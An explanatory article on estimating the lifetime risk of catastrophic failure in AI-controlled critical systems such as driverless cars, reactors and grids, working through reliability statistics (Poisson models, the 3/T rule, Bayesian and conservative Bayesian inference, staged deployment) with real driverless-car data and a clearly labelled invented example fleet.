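# Estimating the lifetime risk of catastrophic failure in AI-controlled critical systems

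## What is being estimated: failures, exposure and risk over a lifetime

The lifetime risk of an AI-controlled critical system is the probability that it will fail catastrophically at least once between deployment and retirement. The system might run a power grid, a reactor, a vehicle fleet or part of a weapons command. It may operate for thirty years or more, and the harm from a single failure in that time can outweigh the benefits of decades of reliable service.

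The methods for estimating this number come mostly from reliability engineering, which has managed equipment failure in heavy industry since just after the Second World War. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that its principles apply to AI, provided that engineers rethink what counts as stress, repair and exposure. Benchmark scores are of little use because they measure average performance on test items, and a catastrophic failure is so rare that it barely changes an average. The operating record is also usually short compared with the system's remaining life, and in most cases it contains no catastrophe.

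### Where AI already has control

Driverless cars are the clearest case of AI in charge. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had 3,000 vehicles driving over four million miles a week, and about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any given time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the software does the driving. Remote staff answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the software can use or reject their answers. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that, among remote staff, only the US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle.

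Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The driverless-truck company Aurora wrote in a letter to the office that its specialists can only give a truck information or advice.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how hard it can be to separate software failures from human ones. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus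 with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. A person supplied the wrong fact and the software acted on it, so an estimate that covered only the software, or only the staff, would miss the event. The estimate needs to cover the risk from the software and staff working together.

In nuclear plants, AI is further from the controls. Nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations in 2026 and most accepted, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes IEEE Spectrum. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes a product launched in August to assist plant staff. US rules still reserve a reactor's controls for licensed operators. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel,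 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the US. Such control doesn't require AI, but an AI controller would need the same connection to the reactor.

Grid companies are in between. They use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and staff act on the results. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, and reports that this holds back wider use. The US Energy Department is funding tools meant to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

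### Rates, demands and the lifetime formula

Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. It might be measured in miles for a car and in site-years for a power station, where a site-year is one year of running at one site. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. One failure per hundred site-years is a rate of 0.01 per site-year. The rate can change as the system ages or its makers modify it.

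A failure rate suits a system that works all the time. A reactor's emergency shutdown system mostly waits, and has to act only when something else goes wrong. Each such call is a demand, and the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Faults in a waiting system can go unnoticed for years, like a flat spare tyre. Multiplying the probability of failure on demand by the rate of demands gives a failure rate. If a plant needs its shutdown system once every ten years, and the system fails on one demand in a thousand, then unprotected emergencies occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 per year, or one every 10,000 years.

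To get from a rate to a lifetime risk, the usual starting point is the Poisson process. This is a model in which events arrive independently of one another at a given rate, so that a failure this year makes one next year neither more nor less likely. Cut the exposure into a great many thin slices, each with a tiny chance of failure. The chance of getting through every slice is the product of the chances of getting through each, and as the slices get thinner that product approaches exp(−Λ), where Λ (lambda) is the expected number of failures over the whole exposure. So:

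lifetime risk = 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ = the sum, over all periods, of (failure rate in the period × exposure in the period)

With a constant rate and one site running for 30 years, the compounding looks like this:

| Rate per year | Λ over 30 years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

When Λ is small, the lifetime risk is almost exactly Λ, so simple addition is accurate enough. When Λ is larger, addition overstates the risk because it counts a lifetime with more than one failure once for each failure. For example, adding a 1% risk thirty times gives 30%, but the lifetime risk is 26%.

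Summing the yearly rates matters when the rate changes over time. If a site's rate is 1% a year for its first five years and 0.1% a year for the remaining twenty-five, Λ is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, which gives a lifetime risk of about 7%. The first five years account for two thirds of that risk. Applying the later rate to all thirty years would give a lifetime risk of only 3%.

The assumption that failures are independent can be wrong. Pan and colleagues checked it on California road tests from December 2017 to November 2019, using disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. They computed a dispersion figure that should be close to 1 if the events follow a Poisson process around the fitted trend. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, so Waymo's and Pony AI's counts varied from month to month far more than independent events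 would. For the same expected number of failures over a lifetime, clustering lowers the chance of having at least one but raises the chance that, if one occurs, others will too.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if somebody knew for certain that a site's failure rate was 0.1% a year, whether it failed within thirty years would still be a matter of luck, with a probability of about 3 in 100. Changing that probability would require changing the system rather than studying it further.

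In practice nobody knows the failure rate. It might be 0.1% or 1%, because the assessor's evidence is limited, and more evidence can reduce this doubt. Engineers call it epistemic uncertainty, and they use aleatory uncertainty for the role of chance in whether a failure occurs, which remains even when the rate is known. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as percentages.

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about the failure rate by assigning probabilities to its possible values. The prior is the set of probabilities an assessor starts with before looking at the operating record, and the posterior is the set after taking the record into account. Suppose an assessor begins with even odds between catastrophe rates of 1% and 0.1% per site-year, then sees 100 site-years without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record is 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower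 one, so the probabilities shift from 50% each to about 29% for the higher rate and 71% for the lower. The higher rate is still plausible, so an estimate of lifetime risk has to include uncertainty about the rate as well as the role of chance in whether a failure occurs at any given rate.

### The example fleet, and what to settle first

None of the real cases above includes all the numbers needed for a worked estimate, so the example fleet is invented. It has 50 sites, all run by the same AI controller, and a planned life of 30 years, which makes 1,500 site-years of exposure. In its first three years, or 150 site-years, the fleet has had no catastrophic failure.

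Estimating lifetime risk requires a definition of catastrophic failure. The severity threshold should be written down before the data come in, because it can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Waymo publishes crash rates at several levels of severity for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. Crashes with any reported injury occurred 0.67 times per million miles, more than sixty times the rate of 0.01 for crashes with a serious injury or a death. The rate of these serious crashes for human drivers in the same areas was 0.21. Even the stricter definition is too loose for a lifetime estimate. At four million miles a week, it implies about two such crashes a year, so the chance of at least one over a decade is practically 100%, however well the cars compare with people. A useful threshold for that fleet would have to be higher, perhaps a single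 fault that injures people in many cars at once.

The unit of exposure should track the opportunities for failure. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest using cycles of use or calls to the algorithm for many AI systems, and miles for cars, rather than calendar time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Similarly, an estimate of how often driverless cars pass stopped school buses should probably count encounters with stopped school buses, because including miles with no chance of this failure, such as highway miles at midnight, would dilute the rate.

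Lifetime risk can be calculated for one site or for the whole fleet, and the two figures can differ greatly. If each site in the example fleet has a 1% chance of a catastrophe over its 30 years, the manager of one site may find that risk acceptable. But the owner of all fifty sites faces a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, chance of at least one catastrophe. A regulator responsible for the whole country should care about the fleet figure.

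An estimate must also specify a configuration, the exact combination of model version, software, tools, permissions and procedures to which the evidence applies. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the configuration actually in use, and that whatever is affected by a change to a prompt, model or workflow should be tested again. In the school bus case, Waymo had notified regulators in December 2025, a month before the Austin incident, of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Miles driven before an update are evidence about a somewhat different system. The configuration also includes the remote staff and the wording of the questions they receive.

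The last element is the tolerable lifetime risk, which is a value judgement rather than a statistical result and varies greatly between industries. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates that the highest risk well-run US oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, which would compound to about 10% over thirty missions. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because their designers accept more risk from faults in exchange for better protection against the enemy.

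The tolerable lifetime risk for the example fleet is 1% in total across all 50 sites and 30 years. Solving 1 − exp(−1,500 × r) = 0.01 for the rate r gives −ln(0.99) ÷ 1,500, or about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per site-year, which is roughly one every 150,000 site-years.

### Why collections of incidents give no rates

Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases mainly from news reports, and found 72 that bore on reliability. Of those 72, 29 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. That percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general, because journalists are more likely to report failures that hurt people. The 72 incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody recorded how many systems were running without making the news, or for how long. Pan and colleagues use such incident narratives to classify causes and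 decline to compute rates from them.

The California road tests show why failure counts need to be divided by miles driven. Waymo had about four times as many disengagements as Zoox (224 versus 58), but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593 versus 0.083). Counts can also mislead within one company. As Waymo notes about its own crash data, when a fleet drives more miles each year, its crash count can rise while its crash rate falls.

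Sometimes only the operator has the denominator. All seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether the wrong answer in Austin was one error in a thousand answers or one in ten million, and the first rate would produce far more errors as the fleet grows. An outside assessor of a lifetime estimate should ask for the exposure data before asking about the statistics.

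### Targets already in use

The best-known numerical target in safety engineering comes from civil aviation, where each catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Regulators derived this target from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore considered 10⁻⁷ per hour a reasonable limit for all systems together. Dividing that limit among perhaps a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

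A required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour looks less strict when multiplied by the exposure. Littlewood and Strigini report that it amounts to a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year. They find the requirement reasonable because any one system is only one of many on board, but they reject the idea that anyone could demonstrate it for complex software. They also cite a processor for urban trains with a required failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour, or one failure in more than 100 million years.

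Reactor goals are looser per unit of exposure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage, meaning serious overheating of the fuel. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set the same figure for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. The US benchmark is a workable proxy for the goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death by accident or by cancer that people nearby already face. Core damage does not always lead to a public catastrophe, because a containment building may still hold the radioactive material in.

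IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protective system that acts on rare demands, level 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. For a system in continuous control, the levels are bands of dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ at level 1 to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ at level 4. The level required depends on the hazard. If a dangerous condition arises once in ten years and society will tolerate an accident once in 20,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which requires level 3. For software, however, the standard mostly prescribes development practices for each level, so compliance with level 4 does not mean that a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour has been measured.

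These targets use different units and cover different events, so a direct ranking would mislead. It is still instructive to apply each rate to the exposure of the example fleet, with every site running around the clock:

| Rate | Chance of at least one such failure in 1,500 site-years |
|---|---|
| Core damage, existing reactors: 10⁻⁴ per year | 14% |
| Core damage, new reactors: 10⁻⁵ per year | 1.5% |
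| IEC 61508 level 3, continuous: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | 12% to 73% |
| IEC 61508 level 4, continuous: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1.3% to 12% |
| Civil aviation, one failure condition: 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1.3% |
| Example fleet (invented): 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per site-year | 1% |

A 1% lifetime risk is a more demanding target for the example fleet than it looks, because it allows only about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ catastrophic failures per hour. That is stricter than the aviation figure and slightly below the bottom of level 4, the lowest rate that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single system. The fleet has run for 150 site-years without a catastrophic failure, but at the required rate we would expect only 0.001 failures in that time.

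## What a record without accidents can show

The fleet in the invented example ran for three years, or 150 site-years, without an accident. That record rules out a very dangerous controller, but it is weak evidence that the fleet will meet its target of a 1% lifetime risk. A controller with a failure rate a thousand times higher than the target allows would still have had a 37% chance of producing the same record.

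### The 3/T rule

If the failure rate r is constant, the chance of no failure over an exposure T is exp(−rT), which shrinks as r grows. We should reject rates that would make a clean record too unlikely, and statisticians usually set the threshold at 5%. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T.

For the example fleet, the limit is 3/150, or 0.02 catastrophic failures per site-year. At that rate, we would expect 27 catastrophic failures in the remaining 1,350 site-years. The target is about 3,000 times lower, at 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per site-year. Showing at 95% confidence that the fleet meets it would take 2.996 ÷ (6.7 × 10⁻⁶), or about 447,000 failure-free site-years, which is nearly 9,000 years for fifty sites. At 50% confidence, 0.69 replaces 2.996 and the time falls to about 2,100 years.

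The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.02, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.02, which nobody can calculate without a prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that people base decisions on both kinds of "confidence", although the two mean very different things.

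The rule also works for demands. To show that a protective system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 demands in a row without a failure. A plant that needs its shutdown system once in ten years will never produce that many, so engineers have to get them from tests. Failures raise the 95% limit from about 3/T to about 4.7/T after one failure, 6.3/T after two and 7.8/T after three.

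The reasoning so far treats the 150 site-years as independent chances to fail, which overstates the evidence when every site runs the same controller. A fault might strike all 50 sites on the same day, for example because the software mishandles a date. Such a fault has had only three years in which to appear, rather than 150, so the upper limit on such events is one per year.

### The chance of completing the planned life

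An owner usually wants to know whether the fleet will get to retirement without a catastrophe, and a limit on the rate doesn't answer that. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event itself. As a prior they use a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b, in which the probability of a rate λ is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ). The chance of a clean record of length t₀ at that rate is exp(−λt₀). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with b replaced by b + t₀, so b acts like clean exposure that the assessor has already credited to the system. Averaging the chance of surviving a further exposure t over this posterior gives:

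probability of no failure in a further t = ((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

An assessor who claims to know nothing beforehand can set a = 1 and b = 0, which gives every possible rate the same weight. The formula then becomes t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, a system with a clean record has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without an accident. The example fleet has completed 150 site-years and has 1,350 left, so its chance of finishing its life without an accident is 150 ÷ 1,500, or 10%.

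The 10% figure is somewhat suspect because it comes from giving equal weight to every failure rate, however high. This assumes from the start that the system will almost certainly fail at once, and few people would deploy a controller if they believed that. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, sets a to 0.5 and gives the same fleet a 32% chance. The choice of prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but a record with no failures contains too little information to make the two estimates agree.

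With a strong prior, by contrast, the operating record barely changes the estimate. Suppose an assessor starts with a = 1 and b = 150,000 site-years, equivalent to expecting about one catastrophe per 150,000 site-years. The risk over the remaining life is 0.892% without the fleet's record and 0.891% with it, so the fleet meets its target almost entirely because of the prior. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with a system that needed a median time to failure of a million hours but had a test budget of only a thousand hours. To conclude that the system met the requirement, the assessor would have to believe it did before the test began. They add that classical and Bayesian methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong, so switching between them won't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

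### Test times of a million years

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait with one unit on test is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units it is still 114 years, and they note that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten units. One failure would also be too few for a precise estimate.

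An exception is a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one, because engineers can compress centuries of its operation into a much shorter test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A protective system that waits for rare demands might fit this description. A flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second, does not, and neither would an AI that continuously adjusts a power grid. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which may take much longer than producing it.

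In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars, asking how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. By the 3/T rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it was no worse. If the fleet did have some fatal crashes, it would need about 5 billion miles to show that its death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. When Zhao and colleagues revisited the calculation in 2020, Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

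### The driverless record in 2026

Waymo has since passed 271 million miles with no human driver, close to the RAND figure. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on which outcome we count.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, same areas | Approximate crashes, Waymo against human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 |
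| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 |
| Death alone | not published | – | – |

The evidence on serious injuries is strong, even though it rests on only about three events. The 95% upper limit is 7.8 ÷ 271, or 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Operating records work well here because the human rate is high enough that we would expect dozens of crashes in 271 million miles, far more than the three or so that occurred.

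The same distance is too short to show much about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in that many miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars are as safe as people. Waymo gives this shortage of miles as its reason for not reporting deaths separately. Showing a death rate one-tenth that of human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about twelve more years at four million miles a week.

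A count of deaths would also need a rule about whose failure caused them. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after another car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they allow a fair comparison with human drivers but are a poor measure of how often the software fails. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off.

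Outside researchers have found a similar advantage. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). According to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. By itself, this underreporting would make human drivers look safer than they are.

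However, the record covers only particular conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo says the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect on road safety so far, but the current release has driven only some of those miles. The crashes recorded over the 271 million miles were also mostly separate. They are weak evidence about a single fault that would injure people in many cars at once, because cars that share a release are not independent trials of it.

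### Conservative Bayesian inference

The gamma prior requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which is more than assessors can justify. Someone who has reviewed a system's design and tests might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level", but not the shape of the whole distribution. With few or no failures in the record, the answer depends on that shape. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statement that the assessor can defend. It considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the most pessimistic result.

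Zhao and colleagues apply it to driverless cars with three inputs. The first is ε, the failure rate the developers aimed for. The second is θ, the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. The third is a lower limit on the failure rate, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n miles with no failure, that the rate is below a required level p, which is less strict than ε.

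To find the worst case, think about where to place the probability so that a clean record helps as little as possible. An amount θ has to go somewhere at or below ε. The worst place is exactly at ε, since among the good rates that one makes a clean record least likely. The remaining 1 − θ should go where it violates the requirement and yet is hard to detect, which is just above p. Much worse systems would probably have failed already, so the record would count heavily against them. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues confirms that a prior with only two points gives the lowest possible confidence. For small rates and a clean record, it comes to:

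confidence that the rate is below p = θ·exp(−εn) ÷ [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

Solving for n gives the exposure needed to reach a confidence c:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

In the main example, the requirement is the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the goal is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the developers met the goal needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the requirement, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Being conservative about the prior can therefore mean less testing as well as more, provided that the assessor has good grounds for the 90%.

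The method is practical when the requirements are looser. If the requirement is one failure in 1,000 miles and the goal is one in 10,000, the 90% assessor needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure. The same numbers could apply to a protective system that has to work on 999 out of 1,000 demands, which a test team could check in an ordinary project.

A clean record adds little for the invented example fleet. Suppose its developers aimed for a rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ per site-year, a tenth of the required rate, and an assessor is 90% sure that they succeeded. Reaching 95% confidence in the requirement would take about 124,000 clean site-years, or 2,500 years of operation. The 150 site-years to date raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.01%. They do support 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.005 per site-year, a quarter of the 3/T limit. But a rate at that bound would still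 mean nearly seven expected catastrophes in the fleet's remaining life.

The method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however long the system runs without an accident, because the assessor has offered no opinion about rates below the goal. Zhao and colleagues regard this limit as a strength, since a complete prior would include an opinion about those rates that nobody holds.

### When the record contains a few failures

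Earlier versions of conservative Bayesian inference came from fields such as nuclear protection, where assessors would consider only records with no failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with k failures, because driverless cars do crash. The probability of the record at a rate x is then proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which peaks at the observed rate k/n. The two points of the worst-case prior also move. A system with a rate near zero would hardly ever fail, so once a failure has happened, the worst-case prior usually puts the optimistic θ at the floor.

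After one death, the 90% assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to show a death rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, whereas an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. After 43 deaths, showing a rate 20% better than that of human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference is in the interest of public safety because the other methods build in unjustified optimism.

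These larger figures warrant caution because they depend on the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile for illustration. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the 3.9 billion miles would drop to 2.2 billion. The floor makes almost no difference while the record is clean, but anyone who uses the method on a record with failures should justify it as carefully as the 90%. Historical data on mechanical failures would be one source, and the floor they support would probably be well above 10⁻¹⁵.

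A company might call its first fatal crash bad luck and ask for permission to keep driving. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles it would have to drive without another fatal crash before it could make its earlier claim again. The number depends on how far it had driven before the crash. As that distance grows without limit, the number approaches 1/ε, which is about 9 billion miles in their example.

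### Expanding in stages

Most operators start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, formalize this practice by directly calculating the probability of no accident over the next stretch of operation, rather than making a claim about the accident rate. The choice matters because the worst case depends on which quantity is being estimated. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since derived further worst-case results for the probability of future failure-free operation.

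Bishop and colleagues require only one prior belief, a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault. A system without such a fault will never cause an accident of this kind, however long it runs. If the system does have one, its failure rate could be anything, so they use the rate that gives the most pessimistic forecast. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a high rate would probably have caused an accident already and a low one would probably cause none in the whole future period either.

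With P = 0.92 and a forecast period five times as long as the record, the failure rate that gives the highest risk is one at which a faulty system has about a 69% chance of surviving the record and an 84% chance of failing in the forecast period. The clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 8% to 5.7%. Multiplying 5.7% by 84% gives a risk of just under 5%. So whatever the distribution of failure rates, a clean record supports 95% confidence that the system won't fail for about five times the length of the record.

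That multiple applies to the amount of operation, and it applies to calendar time only if the fleet stays the same size. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady pace, total operation grows with the square of time, so the fleet reaches the end of the forecast period much sooner. If k is the multiple in operation, the multiple in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1. For k = 5 this is 1.45, so one year without accidents supports a forecast of about a year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens the forecast further. In one of their examples, doubling production after five years reduces the period covered from 7.2 years to 5.8.

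| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Multiple of past operation covered at 95% confidence | Multiple in calendar time, steadily growing fleet | Example fleet (invented): time covered after 3 clean years at constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 | 15 years |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 | 3 years |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7 months |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 6 weeks |

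The first row applies to the example fleet, whose size is constant. After five clean years, the method would give 95% confidence for the remaining twenty-five, but the fleet's target is 99%. After three clean years, with 27 to go, a prior of 0.92 leaves a risk of up to 5.7%. To bring the worst case down to 1%, the assessor would have to start with P = 0.986. With no operating record, the assessor would need P = 0.99, because in the worst case a faulty system is sure to fail eventually. Three years of clean operation across 50 sites have therefore reduced the prior confidence the assessor needs from 99% to 98.6%.

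One accident removes all of this confidence, because a system that has failed through a design fault cannot be free of them. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right response to an early accident. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, the public should be alarmed. But a very large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have an accident, and the method does not apply after that.

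### What could justify the prior

How well staged deployment works depends on the initial probability that the system has no dangerous fault. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A 92% probability that such a controller has no dangerous fault is very hard to defend, and Bishop and colleagues don't try to. They consider a zero failure rate plausible for very simple systems, but not in general for the control functions of driverless cars, which are complex and rely heavily on machine learning.

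Careful development is not enough either. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software, which was expensive and heavily checked, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

A developer might argue instead that every system it has built this way has turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that argument. If nothing is known beforehand, then after n successes in n attempts the expected probability that the next attempt will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The developer would need eleven earlier systems, all successes, to reach 0.92, and 68 to reach the example fleet's 0.986. Each success would have to mean that the system had no dangerous fault, which itself takes a long record to establish. The earlier systems would also have to resemble the new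 one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

The more promising route is to base the prior on a separate safety monitor rather than on the learned controller. Many driverless cars have such a monitor, which checks for violations of preset limits and can take emergency action. Bishop and colleagues describe one that detects a fixed obstacle by lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and brakes if the car is approaching too quickly. Assessors might be able to verify a function this simple thoroughly. If the monitor reliably prevents catastrophe whatever the controller does, they can base the prior on the monitor and treat the controller as a source of demands on it.

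They find this plausible for a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine, where the surroundings are simple and safety can take priority over speed. They would not claim it for consumer cars on public roads. Traffic can create dangers that no simple detector recognises and no simple manoeuvre avoids, and a monitor that stopped the car whenever safety was uncertain would make it useless as transport. In the Austin school bus case, the road past the bus may well have been clear, and the danger came from what the flashing lights meant.

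An AI-controlled power station or grid probably lies somewhere between the mine and the public road. Some of its catastrophes have simple physical signs, such as a temperature or pressure above a limit, that a simple device can act on. Others might build up from a series of commands that each look normal. A strong prior for the monitor covers only the first kind, and even there it can fail if the designers misunderstood a hazard. Littlewood and Strigini expected in 1993 that mathematical proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. But a proof has a similar limitation, because it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

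Bishop and colleagues offer a weaker version for assessors who can't defend a failure rate of exactly zero. The assessor must instead be confident that the rate is low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. For the example fleet, keeping that addition below 0.1% over the remaining life requires a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per site-year or less. By the 3/T rule, demonstrating this from operation alone would take around four million accident-free site-years, so the evidence would again have to come from the design.

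The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it will change. Engineers in safety-critical industries traditionally avoid changing critical functions for this reason. If an operator updates a learned controller often, the forecast would cover only the period between releases, unless the operator could show that each update left the system at least as safe as before.

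## Fitting the trend of lesser failures

A system that has had no catastrophes has usually had plenty of smaller failures, such as false alarms, unnecessary shutdowns and moments when staff had to take over. Engineers can use these failures in a reliability growth model to measure how fast the system is improving. They record each failure against the exposure at which it happened, fit a falling failure rate to the data and extend the curve into the future. This method can forecast the lesser failures fairly well, but forecasting catastrophes also requires evidence of how the lesser failures relate to them, which is much harder to get.

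In the invented example fleet, the lesser failure is an unplanned handover, when a site's operators have to take control from the AI. The fleet had 60 handovers in its first 50 site-years, 36 in the next 50 and 30 in the 50 after that, for a total of 126 in three years.

### Four growth models

In all of these models, a system starts with many faults, each failure reveals one, and engineers remove it, so failures become rarer. The models differ in how much each repair lowers the failure rate. In the formulas below, t is the exposure so far and N(t) is the expected number of failures up to that point. The failure rate is the slope of N(t).

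The power-law model goes back to James Duane, an engineer at General Electric who noticed in the 1960s that failure records from very different machines followed the same kind of curve. Larry Crow later turned it into a statistical model at AMSAA, a US Army analysis agency, so engineers also call it the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model:

N(t) = (t/η)ᵝ, with failure rate (β/η) × (t/η)ᵝ⁻¹

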